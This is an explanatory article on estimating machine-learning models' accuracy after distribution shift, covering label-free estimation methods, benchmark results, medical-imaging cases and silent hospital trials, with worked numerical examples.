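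The average entropy of a network's predictions on the new images, which also needs no labels, had a correlation of 0.73. This fits Guillory and colleagues' finding that the network's uncertainty was more useful than a distance between datasets. However, entropy did better than ID error only on the rotated digits, and did worse on the other two collections.

Some developers try to make d small by training a network until its features look the same in both settings. Vedantam and colleagues point out that this can make λ larger. If the network matches the settings by giving new cats the same features as ID dogs, the classifier will misclassify all the new cats.

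### A bound based on disagreement

The Ben-David bound covers every classifier in the family and the worst possible labels, but a developer needs a bound for only one classifier, and the real labels are not chosen to make it fail. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) used these two differences to derive a tighter bound.

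For two classifiers h and g, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, g) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on ID data.

A classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels. If y\* is the rule that gives every input its correct label, then

new error of h = ID error of h + Δ(h, y\*).

This formula is exact, but nobody knows y\* on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y\* with a second classifier, the critic, trained to agree with h on ID data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic is a pessimistic guess at the correct labels. If its discrepancy with h is at least as large as that of the true labels, using it in the formula gives an upper limit on the error on the new data.

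Suppose a network has an ID error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of ID examples and 33% of new ones. The discrepancy is 30 points, so the limit is 40%, plus a margin for chance in the samples. With n ID examples, m new ones and a probability δ that chance makes the bound fail, the margin is

√[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)].

For 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is 4.8 points, so the network's accuracy in the new setting should be at least 55.2%. If the developer had only 68 new examples, as in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets, the margin would be about 19 points.

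The bound depends on how complex the critic can be. A critic that could learn any rule might agree with the network on every ID example and disagree on every new one, which would make the bound useless. One that is too simple might miss the network's real errors. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics on the network's features or output scores. They justify this with earlier evidence that a linear classifier on such features can often do well even after a large shift, so the true labels are probably close to some simple rule.

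The paper's title says "almost" because the bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy with the network is at least as large as the true labels' discrepancy. This assumption is less likely to hold after domain-adversarial training, which makes ID and new data look the same in the network's features. A linear critic then cannot agree with the network on one set and disagree on the other, so its discrepancy is small whatever the true error is. With critics that used the output scores, the bound held in about 99% of tests on ordinarily trained networks and 75% of tests on domain-adversarial ones. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from the assumption, which is harder to do for a method whose assumption is unstated.

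But the developer can't confirm the assumption without labels from the new setting. Apart from the margin for chance, assuming that the critic is pessimistic enough is the same as assuming that the bound holds.

### What each method assumes

The table gives each method's assumption and a kind of shift that would violate it.

| Method | Assumption | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The network is calibrated on the new data | Unfamiliar images that it classifies confidently but wrongly |
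| Difference of confidences | Accuracy falls in step with confidence, as it did on any shifts used to fit the relation | A shift from photographs to drawings, if the relation came from blur and noise |
| Average thresholded confidence | Confident wrong answers still balance unconfident right ones | The real signal becomes weaker as a shortcut fails |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | A shortcut that all the networks share stops working |
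| Ben-David bound without λ | One classifier in the family does well in both settings | The correct labels change |
| Disagreement-based bound | Some simple critic disagrees with the network at least as much as the true labels do | New data that the network's features can't distinguish from ID data, but with different labels |

All six methods can fail when the correct labels change but the inputs do not. Such changes occur in practice. Epic and the University of Michigan, for example, used different definitions of sepsis. If a hospital switched from one definition to the other, its patients, records and model scores would stay the same, so every method in the table would give the same estimate as before, even if the model's accuracy had changed. To notice the problem, someone at the hospital would have to know how its staff decide which patients have sepsis.

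## How well the forecasts have done

Every way of estimating accuracy without labels relies on an assumption that some shift will violate. To find out how often that happens in practice, Yu, Li and colleagues (*ODP-Bench*, 2025) ran ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. Earlier tests had mostly used variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This one adds wildlife photographs, satellite images, tissue slides, chest X-rays and two collections of text.

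### Ranking models without labels

On each dataset, a method gave every model a score, and the researchers compared the order of the scores with the order of the models' true accuracies. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7.

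| Dataset | New data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++ | New surroundings, such as grass or water | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected photographs | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions at their most severe | 0.933 | 0.556 | 0.933 | 4 |
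| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0 |
| TerraInc | New wildlife cameras | 0.370 | 0.282 | 0.422 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only chest X-rays of ill women | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | 1 |

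Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, though not all their results fit this pattern. Only four methods were effective on corrupted ImageNet photographs, the same number as on sketches, while nine were effective on NICO++, a set of natural photographs. The researchers suggest that NICO++ is easy because it mostly involves covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not.

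The choice of method matters at least as much. Agreement scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, thresholded confidence on 19, and difference of confidences on only five.

One method, meta-distribution energy, usually gives better models lower scores, so its correlations are negative even when it ranks the models well. On CIFAR-10-C its correlation was −0.832. If its scores were reversed, all ten methods would be effective on that dataset, and their average correlation would rise from 0.75 to 0.91.

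A developer can correct a score that runs backwards by reversing it, but only if its direction stays the same from one dataset to the next. Confidence optimal transport, which compares the labels a network predicts on new data with the true label frequencies in the old data, had a correlation of 0.980 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.960 on Waterbirds. Someone who used it to choose a model for waterbirds on land would probably have picked one of the worst, and could not have learned from the unlabelled photographs that the ranking needed reversing.

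### Confident mistakes about the worst group

The last three datasets in the table contain shortcuts, and for each one the researchers tested models only on the group for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, where models learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour, a network may predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because of such overconfidence.

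It could also explain why some correlations are negative. Suppose model A relies heavily on gender. Its average confidence on photographs of blond men is 95%, but it classifies only 20% of them correctly. Model B relies on gender less, so its average confidence is 70% and it classifies 60% of them correctly. Any method that estimates accuracy from confidence will wrongly rank A above B.

Another possible explanation is that every example in these test sets has the same correct label. Optimal transport assumes that label frequencies hardly change, so Yu and colleagues accept that the comparison may be unfair to it. To check whether single-label test sets were a more general problem, they tested five methods on PACS, the images in different artistic styles, one category at a time. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in all seven categories, so having only one label in a test set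 doesn't by itself make these methods fail.

This supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because PACS has seven categories and CelebA has two, and their images differ in many other ways. A stronger test would add a shortcut to one dataset and change nothing else.

The results for the worst groups are also noisy. CelebA's worst group has only 180 test photographs, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the ranking used to judge the forecasts is partly luck. The 30 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since they are six combinations of architecture and pre-training, each with five random seeds. An agreement score of 0.162 is therefore hard to tell from zero, and even the strong correlations on these three datasets may be partly due to chance.

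The Camelyon17 result is harder to dismiss, because it comes from 85,054 test images and 90 models. Ranking these models by agreement did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.637. But the developer would have had a warning, even without labels, because Baek and colleagues had already found that agreement on these slides doesn't follow a line.

### What a good ranking leaves out

A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know how accurate it will be, and a method can rank models perfectly without estimating their accuracy well. Suppose four models have true accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and a method estimates them at 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%. The order is right, so the rank correlation ρ is 1, but the last estimate is 36 points too high. If four models are all between 80% and 82% accurate, a method can also get every estimate within two points and still rank them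 in reverse order.

Some of the rankings were also easy to predict. Accuracy on the original ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2's re-collected photographs almost perfectly, so a developer could have ranked the models on ImageNet-V2 very well without any of the ten methods. ODP-Bench would be more informative if it had included in-distribution accuracy as an eleventh method.

A good overall ranking also doesn't guarantee a good choice among the top models, which are the ones a developer choosing a model mostly cares about. In one NICO++ test, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.952 across all the models, but only 0.455 among the ten it rated highest.

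### Errors in percentage points

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method called FRAP and compared it with older ones in 18 test settings. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. "Thresholded transport" is a version of optimal transport that also uses a threshold.

| Test setting (error in points) | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Thresholded transport | FRAP |
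|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic shifts | 21.3 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Average of all 18 settings | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Thresholded confidence was off by 8.5 points on average, but by 1.5 in one setting and 19.6 in another, so the average is a poor guide to its error in a new setting. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its errors were smaller on natural shifts than on synthetic ones, so natural shifts are not always harder to forecast.

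An average error of 6.5 points is large, more than half the drop in ImageNet models' accuracy on the re-collected photographs. For a classifier that is 80% accurate, labelling only 24 randomly chosen examples gives an estimate with about the same average error. Methods that use no labels are therefore most useful where even a few dozen labels cannot be obtained.

FRAP's new idea is to use a second model, CLIP. The method blends the classifier's probabilities with CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident, then measures how well the classifier's probabilities fit the blend. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a cat, while CLIP gives 30% and 70%. The classifier gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 56% of the weight, so the blend is 64% dog and 36% cat. The image's score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If CLIP had instead given 70%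 to dog and 30% to cat, the score would have been 0.75. The estimated accuracy is the share of new images that score above a threshold set on ID data, as in average thresholded confidence.

This could catch the classifier's confident errors, which methods based on its own confidence miss. The evidence that it does so reliably is weak. FRAP beat thresholded transport by only 0.2 points on average and was the best method in 6 of the 18 settings. When the researchers replaced CLIP's answers with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points. They see this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that CLIP's knowledge of the images improves the estimate by only about 1.6 points.

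The result also depends on choices that a developer can't check without labels. FRAP rescales the second model's confidence to resemble the classifier's. When the second model was SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, the average error was 7.3 points with this step and 5.7 with a fixed scale. A second model trained on web images also may not help much with images that are rare on the web, such as some hospital scans.

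### Estimates for medical images

MOVAL is a method designed mainly for medical images, where some conditions are much rarer than others. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so MOVAL corrects the confidence of each class separately (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026).

To see why this helps, suppose a skin classifier is 95% confident when it predicts a mole but right 88% of the time, and 60% confident when it predicts melanoma but right 80% of the time. If nine in ten ID predictions are moles, its average confidence is 91.5% and its accuracy is 87.2%, so a single correction subtracts 4.3 points. Now suppose a new clinic sends more suspicious cases, and half of the predictions are melanoma. If nothing else changes, average confidence falls to 77.5% and the single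 correction estimates accuracy at 73.2%, while correcting each class separately gives the true accuracy, 84%.

The researchers then combined several such estimates. On three image-classification tasks, the combined estimate of accuracy was off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Of the 197 shifts tested, 190 were artificial corruptions of CIFAR images, and the other seven were real shifts, in collections of skin photographs from different institutions.

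Accuracy was also the easiest metric to estimate. The error was 15.8 points for sensitivity, the share of real cases the model catches, and 0.08 for AUC. An estimate typically wrong by 0.08 might have missed the 0.107 gap that Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai between their two single-hospital pneumonia detectors.

MOVAL did better relative to older methods on segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or lesion pixel by pixel. For heart scans, it cut the error in the estimated overlap between the network's outline and the correct one from 7.1 points to 3.4. For three-dimensional scans of the prostate and of brain lesions, it cut the error from 16.1 points to 7.7. The tests included artificially altered scans and scans from scanners and sites that had supplied no training data.

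The paper is unusually clear about its method's limits. The method is meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. It works best when the patients are similar and the labels mean the same thing as before, so it is not suited to much of what went wrong with the sepsis model. For more severe shifts, the researchers recommend labelling a small sample from the new setting.

### Learning to forecast from other models

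Another approach is to learn from how earlier models did. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, MetaEvaluator, on the results of many reference models tested on many labelled datasets. It predicts a model's accuracy from three measures of the distance between that model's outputs on old and new data. Adapting it to a new model takes labelled reference data and changes only a short list of numbers that describes the model.

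Guillory and colleagues found that distances alone predicted accuracy badly on natural shifts, but MetaEvaluator can also learn how differently models respond to the same distance. Its average error was 3.8 points on image classification and 3.7 on turning questions into database queries, while the best alternatives were off by 9 or 10. It was trained on synthetic shifts, including 2.5 million images altered by a generative model, but the database-query tests included established benchmarks such as BIRD and Spider 2.0.

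These errors can't be compared directly with FRAP's, because the two papers evidently used shifts or models of different difficulty. Thresholded confidence was off by 17.5 points on images in this study, about twice its average error in the FRAP study.

MetaEvaluator's error also rose when fewer of the architectures in the test were in its reference pool, from 3.1 points when at least three-quarters were to 7.5 points when less than a quarter were. The 7.5-point figure is a better guide for a really new kind of model. Pham and colleagues also report an average error of 4.7 points for five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, using only the models' text output. But the method as defined requires each model's outputs on its own training data, which the developers of such models don't publish, and it isn't clear what replaced those outputs.

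### A forecast with no new data at all

All these methods need unlabelled examples from the new setting. In *PLSP (Pre-hoc Liminal Space Profiling)*, Bansal, Raman and colleagues (2026) claim they can assess a model before any such examples are available.

The method first calculates a score for a known shift. For each input feature and each class, it assumes the old and new values each follow a bell curve and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The feature's credibility is e^(−D). If its mean moves by one standard deviation and its spread stays the same, D is 0.5 and the credibility is 0.61. The model's overall score is an average of these credibilities, with more weight on the features the model uses most.

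The score was 0.97 when a model was trained and tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.46 when it was trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers. Both the score and the model's accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added noise. This is weak evidence that the score predicts accuracy, since almost any measure of how close the test data is to the training data would fall as noise increases. Calculating the score also requires labels, because the new examples must be sorted by class, and a developer who has labels can measure accuracy directly.

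Bansal and colleagues avoid the need for new data by calculating the score for a wide range of hypothetical means and spreads and adding up the results. Models trained on the house numbers got 13.9 and those trained on MNIST 11.0, which the researchers interpret as better generalisation. They didn't check these totals against accuracy on real OOD data. The experiments used only random forests, an older kind of model, on five small image collections reduced to 49 or 64 features per image.

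A more basic problem is that a total over imaginary shifts ranks models in a single order, but their real order depends on the shift, as it did on the ImageNet variants.

### Forecasts for language models

Users of a language model often want to know whether it will get a particular question right, and they can't work that out from its average accuracy. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 18 scales that measure its demands on general abilities. People write the rubrics, and a language model applies them. Another model, called an assessor, learns to predict from the ratings whether the model being tested will answer correctly.

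The ratings can help predict a model's score on a new benchmark when its average score on an old one would mislead. Suppose a model gets 85% of undemanding questions right and 35% of demanding ones. It scores 80% on a benchmark where 90% of the questions are undemanding, but 40% on one where 90% are demanding. Someone who knew how demanding the new questions were could predict this fall, whereas the first score alone would suggest about 80% again.

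The paper reports high predictive power both on new questions of familiar kinds and on new tasks and benchmarks. Moving to new tasks and benchmarks is a real shift, but it is a shift between sets of test questions, not to what people ask in practice. The forecast also depends on the scales covering whatever makes a question hard for a model. For example, an assessor could have predicted GPT-4's trouble with uncommon ciphers only if one of the scales reflected how rare a task is.

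Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a common test for assessors in *PredictaBoard*. It scores a language model and an assessor as a pair, by how many questions the assessor must reject to keep the error rate on the rest within a chosen limit. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a user will accept 5% errors. An assessor meets the limit if it rejects 400 questions and the model gets 30 of the other 600 wrong. Rejecting questions at random would leave the error rate at about 20%. This score is closer to what a user needs than a rank correlation is, but the questions come from existing datasets, so a good result wouldn't guarantee that the assessor works on real requests.

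For some failures, even a tiny error rate is too high. Suppose one request in 100,000 has a 10% chance of getting a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of including no such request. A service that handles a million requests a day would receive about ten of them daily and give a dangerous answer about once a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used small tests to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across many more requests. They estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be informative even when it is very small, rather than just checking whether it produced one. The largest probabilities in a sample rose regularly as the sample grew, so they could extend the trend to larger numbers of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to about a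 thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

The method extrapolates to a much larger number of requests, but not to new kinds of requests. It assumes that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so by the strict definition it forecasts rare in-distribution failures. If people start using the model for something new, or find a new way around its safeguards, the trend from the old requests may no longer hold.

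## What the cases have in common, and what would have given warning

Forecasters rarely know which kind of shift is coming, but the cases above show what evidence would have helped. Researchers did not run every check in the last two columns of the table, so some entries are judgements based on the size of the drop in performance and on how well the methods worked elsewhere.

| Case | What changed | Why accuracy fell or held | Did ID accuracy warn? | Would unlabelled data have? | Would a small labelled sample have? |
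|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on one noise, tested on another | The kind of noise | Training covered only one kind | No | Probably, if the answers piled up in a few categories | Yes, within a dozen images |
| Noise-trained network on JPEG files | Compression altered the noise | The network had adapted to uncompressed noise | No | Perhaps, through lower confidence | Yes |
| Pneumonia detectors | Hospital, patients, labelling standard | The hospital was a shortcut, among other causes | Only when scored hospital by hospital | Doubtful, since AUC is hard to estimate | Only with enough sick patients |
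| COVID-19 detectors | Source of the X-rays | Markers and positioning were shortcuts | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Definition and timing of sepsis, patients | The labels differed, and the model relied partly on doctors' suspicions | No | Not for the change in definition | Yes, with the hospital's own definition |
| Re-collected ImageNet photographs | Less clear pictures | The images were harder for every model | It gave the ranking but not the size of the drop | Usually, to within a few points | Yes, with a few hundred images |
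| 100 copies of BERT | Word overlap stopped indicating the label | A shared shortcut, which some copies used more than others | No | Not on passive sentences, where the copies agreed | Yes |
| 50 copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images | Fine detail disappeared | Training left this behaviour partly to chance | No | Probably, through disagreement between copies | For the overall drop, but not for differences between copies |
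| CLIP on sketches and varied photographs | Style, background and angle | Accuracy held because the web images were varied | No, an equally accurate ResNet-101 did far worse | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-4 on uncommon ciphers | The number of places to shift | The training text had few examples | No | Its own difficulty ratings were no help on questions it got wrong | Yes, within ten messages |

ID accuracy gave a clear warning in almost none of these cases, but a small labelled sample of the new data would have revealed nearly every large drop. Researchers wrote about many of these cases because the ID score had misled someone, so we can't tell from the table how often ID accuracy is misleading.

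### Telling the causes apart

Most of the failures involve missing coverage, a shortcut, underspecification or changed labels, and often more than one of these.

Training data lacks coverage when inputs like those in the new setting are rare or absent from it. A developer can check for this by searching the training data for similar inputs, then adding a few examples from the new setting and retraining. If performance recovers quickly, that supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the new examples may also have contradicted a shortcut the model had learned.

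A developer can identify a shortcut by changing only the suspected feature, as researchers did when they swapped the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. If the prediction changes, the model uses the feature. The developer can then measure how much harm this does by scoring the model on examples where the feature points to the wrong answer.

The sign of underspecification is that copies of a model trained with different random seeds behave differently on new data. If every copy fails in the same way, the cause is more likely a shortcut they all learned or a gap in the training data.

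When the definition of a label changes, the best evidence of how a model will perform comes from labelling the same cases under both definitions. Suppose a yes-or-no model is right on 90% of a hospital's old cases, and the new definition changes 15% of the labels. The model's accuracy under the new definition could be as low as 75%, if it matched the old label in every changed case, or as high as 95%, if the changed cases include every one it originally got wrong. Finding the actual figure requires comparing the model's answers with the new labels.

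Knowing the cause of a failure gives a developer some help in choosing a remedy, but the help is limited. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image collections. They described each image by its label, such as shape, and one other attribute, such as colour. In the training images, they made colour predict shape, made some colours rare, or left some colours out. The test images contained every combination of shape and colour equally often.

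When colour predicted shape, the best method was to generate extra training images with the colours changed. When some values were rare, pre-training on ImageNet did best. But results varied between datasets. Random colour changes were essential on some artificial images and harmful on tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone, and recommended testing under varied conditions. Their comparisons were somewhat generous to the methods, because they mostly tuned each one on validation images that matched the test distribution, which a developer with no data from the new setting can't do.

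### With nothing from the new setting

A developer without any new data can start by listing what is likely to change. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) suggests that hospitals ask whether staff will define or collect the data differently, whether the patients or the clinical setting will differ, and whether medical practice has changed. The list should also include technical details such as file formats.

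The next step is to stress-test the model on each plausible kind of change in the data and score each test separately, because a model can improve on noisy images and on average while getting worse on foggy ones.

Running the tests on models trained from several seeds shows which results vary with the seed even when the ID score does not. If one training run in five produces a model with a hidden weakness, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one such model, and ten runs have an 89% chance.

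To turn the stress tests into a forecast, the developer also has to guess how often each condition will occur. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, suggests sorting conditions into rough levels, from in distribution to very far out of distribution, and estimating the frequency of each. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, 80% on mildly unusual ones and 40% on very unusual ones. If the three kinds make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the inputs, its overall accuracy will be 92.7%. If the share of very unusual inputs is 10% instead, and that of ordinary inputs is 82%, overall accuracy will be 88.3%.

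### Gradual and sudden declines

This kind of forecast is more reliable if accuracy changes smoothly between the conditions the developer has tested, and Lohn argued that it generally does. He questioned the common criticism that AI systems are brittle, meaning that they work very well within certain limits and break outside them. In his view, neural networks don't clearly do either.

On the first half, he compared networks with safety integrity levels, which are roughly the failure rates that engineers accept for parts of critical systems. In one general industrial standard, the least strict level for equipment that operates only occasionally allows about one failure in ten uses. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 mislabeled more than one photograph in ten, even in distribution. The least strict aviation level allows about one failure per 1,000 hours. A classifier labeling ten images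 a second would need to be about 99.999997% accurate to meet it. This calculation counts every wrong label as a failure, which is stricter than necessary because a system with backups can be more reliable than its parts.

Lohn tested five ordinary ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs altered in ten ways, at ten strengths each. Accuracy often fell gradually; under Gaussian blur, it fell in a nearly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. He also cited a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, which got 5.2% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud, compared with 5.8% for human listeners. On Indian-accented speech, the recogniser got 22.9% wrong and the listeners 22.2%. On real noisy recordings, it got 21.6% wrong and they got 11.8%. Lohn acknowledged that some of his own curves fell more suddenly, and that the recogniser might have trained on similar accents and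 noise.

Other cases don't fit a gradual decline. A network trained on noisy images lost most of its accuracy on images with JPEG compression that people could hardly see, and networks trained on one kind of noise performed near chance on another kind that looked much the same. GPT-4 decoded most messages in which each letter had been shifted 1 or 3 places in the alphabet, but almost none with a shift of 2.

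The two sets of results are compatible, because Lohn's curves show what happens as one alteration gets stronger, while the sudden drops come from a change in the kind of input. An average over many images can also look smooth when the network's answer to each image changes abruptly. Suppose each image has a blur strength at which the network starts to get it wrong. If these strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 10, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for each unit of blur. If they all lie between 5.0 and 5.1, accuracy is perfect up to 5.0 and zero after 5.1. A new file format can affect every image at once, which makes a sudden drop more likely.

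A developer who has tested a model on mild and severe blur can make a reasonable guess about how it will handle moderate blur. But those results are a poor guide to how it will handle noise or a new file format, even when the change looks small to a person. Lohn recommended more out-of-distribution testing, and the sudden drops in performance strengthen the case for it.

### With unlabelled data

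A developer with unlabelled examples from the new setting should estimate accuracy with two methods that rely on different assumptions, such as average thresholded confidence and agreement between networks. Average confidence and difference of confidences are a poor pair, because overconfidence on the new data can distort both estimates.

Suppose one method estimates 84% accuracy and the other 70%. The estimates are 14 points apart, so at least one must be wrong by 7 points or more. If the hospital needs 80% accuracy, it should get labels before going further. Two similar estimates are less informative, because both methods can miss changed labels or a shared shortcut.

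### Detecting unusual inputs

Developers can also use unlabelled data to look for individual inputs that differ from the training data. Most detectors score each input on the classifier's confidence or on how far the input's internal features are from those of the training examples, then flag any input whose score passes a threshold.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither score measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs, so it may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The detector's AUC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell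 dogs from cats.

They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 ImageNet models. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the detectors missed more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. Suppose 20 images in a batch of 100 are out-of-distribution. A detector that misses 60% of those and flags 5% of the ordinary images would flag 8 out-of-distribution images and 4 ordinary ones. The total of 12 flags is well below the 20 out-of-distribution images, and a third of the flags are false alarms. In practice, false alarms often have a harmless cause, such as a photograph that contains several objects and has more than one correct label.

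Larger models are better at detecting data unlike their training data, but Li and colleagues found substantial errors even in a very large model trained on web-scale data. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images improved detection on most of their tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that the network should have been able to classify.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't predict a model's accuracy. CLIP classifies many unfamiliar images correctly, while the pneumonia models made mistakes on X-rays that looked ordinary. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at finding a model's errors.

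Detection can still show how much of a forecast lacks evidence. In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) divide a network's internal features into regions and measure its accuracy in each on labelled in-distribution images. They then count how many new images fall in each region, and treat the outcome as unknown for images outside every region.

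Suppose half the new images fall in a region where the network was 95% accurate, 30% fall in one where it was 70% accurate, and 20% fall outside both. The network should get 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 = 68.5% of all the images right and 11.5% wrong, with 20% unknown. Its accuracy is therefore between 68.5% and 88.5%, if its accuracy within each region hasn't changed. That accuracy can change even when every image stays in its region, because a shortcut the network relied on can stop working.

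The flags are most useful when someone can act on them. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver, and a hospital can send flagged scans to a radiologist. But as Lohn points out, a car without a steering wheel has to do something even when its inputs are unfamiliar.

### With labelled data

A random sample of labelled cases from the new setting makes most of these assumptions unnecessary. If a model's accuracy is a and the sample has n cases, the measured accuracy will be within about

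1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

of the true value in 95% of samples. For a model that is 80% accurate, 100 cases give a margin of 7.8 points, or roughly plus or minus 8. With 400 cases the margin is 4 points, and with 1,600 it is 2. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

A hundred cases are enough to reveal a 30-point drop but not a 3-point one. The cases must also be a random sample. If staff label only the scans that a detector has flagged, or those whose diagnosis is easiest to confirm, the result may not apply to the rest.

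A rare subgroup needs its own sample. If 5% of patients belong to it, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be 17.5 points. Labelling another 100 patients chosen at random from the group brings the margin down to about 7 points. The hospital then has to weight each group by its true share when it calculates the overall accuracy.

The same problem arises with rare outcomes. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a test on 375 new chest X-ray exams, only 38 of which came from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours. If a model identified 80% of those cases, the margin of error on that figure would be about 13 percentage points. The 38 exams were 10.1% of the new set, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. If a model identified 80% of the patients who deteriorated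 and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, this change alone would lower the share of its alarms that were correct from about 50% to 31%.

### Silent trials

Hospitals can collect these labels safely with a silent trial. The model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened.

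Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage that would need surgery. On held-out images from the original dataset, its AUC was 0.90. In the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50. It flagged every kidney as blocked, including the 387 that weren't.

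The researchers considered several explanations. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%). Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included.

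They then retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial, in which its AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. This supports the revised system as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the file format, because the model had also trained on data from more recent patients.

A much simpler check, counting how many kidneys the model flagged, would have caught the problem sooner. Judging by its reported error rates, the original model probably flagged about four in ten kidneys in the first test. If it then flagged each of the first 20 in the trial, the count would have shown that something was wrong, months before the surgical outcomes were available. The researchers would still have needed labels to explain the failure and to show that the repair worked.

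Such a dramatic failure may be unusual. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models at Stanford for five weeks, each predicting whether a laboratory test would give an abnormal result. All 12 had a lower AUC than in tests on past records, but only by 0.01 to 0.08. The researchers suggest that patients had changed, that some archived information wasn't available when the models had to make predictions, and that the live records didn't perfectly match the archived ones. Testing on archived records from another hospital could miss problems with the live data. The cloud computing cost less than $300, excluding the cost of the staff who set it up.

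How long a silent trial needs to last depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains. A model that predicts death within six months can't have a complete set of labels in less than six months.

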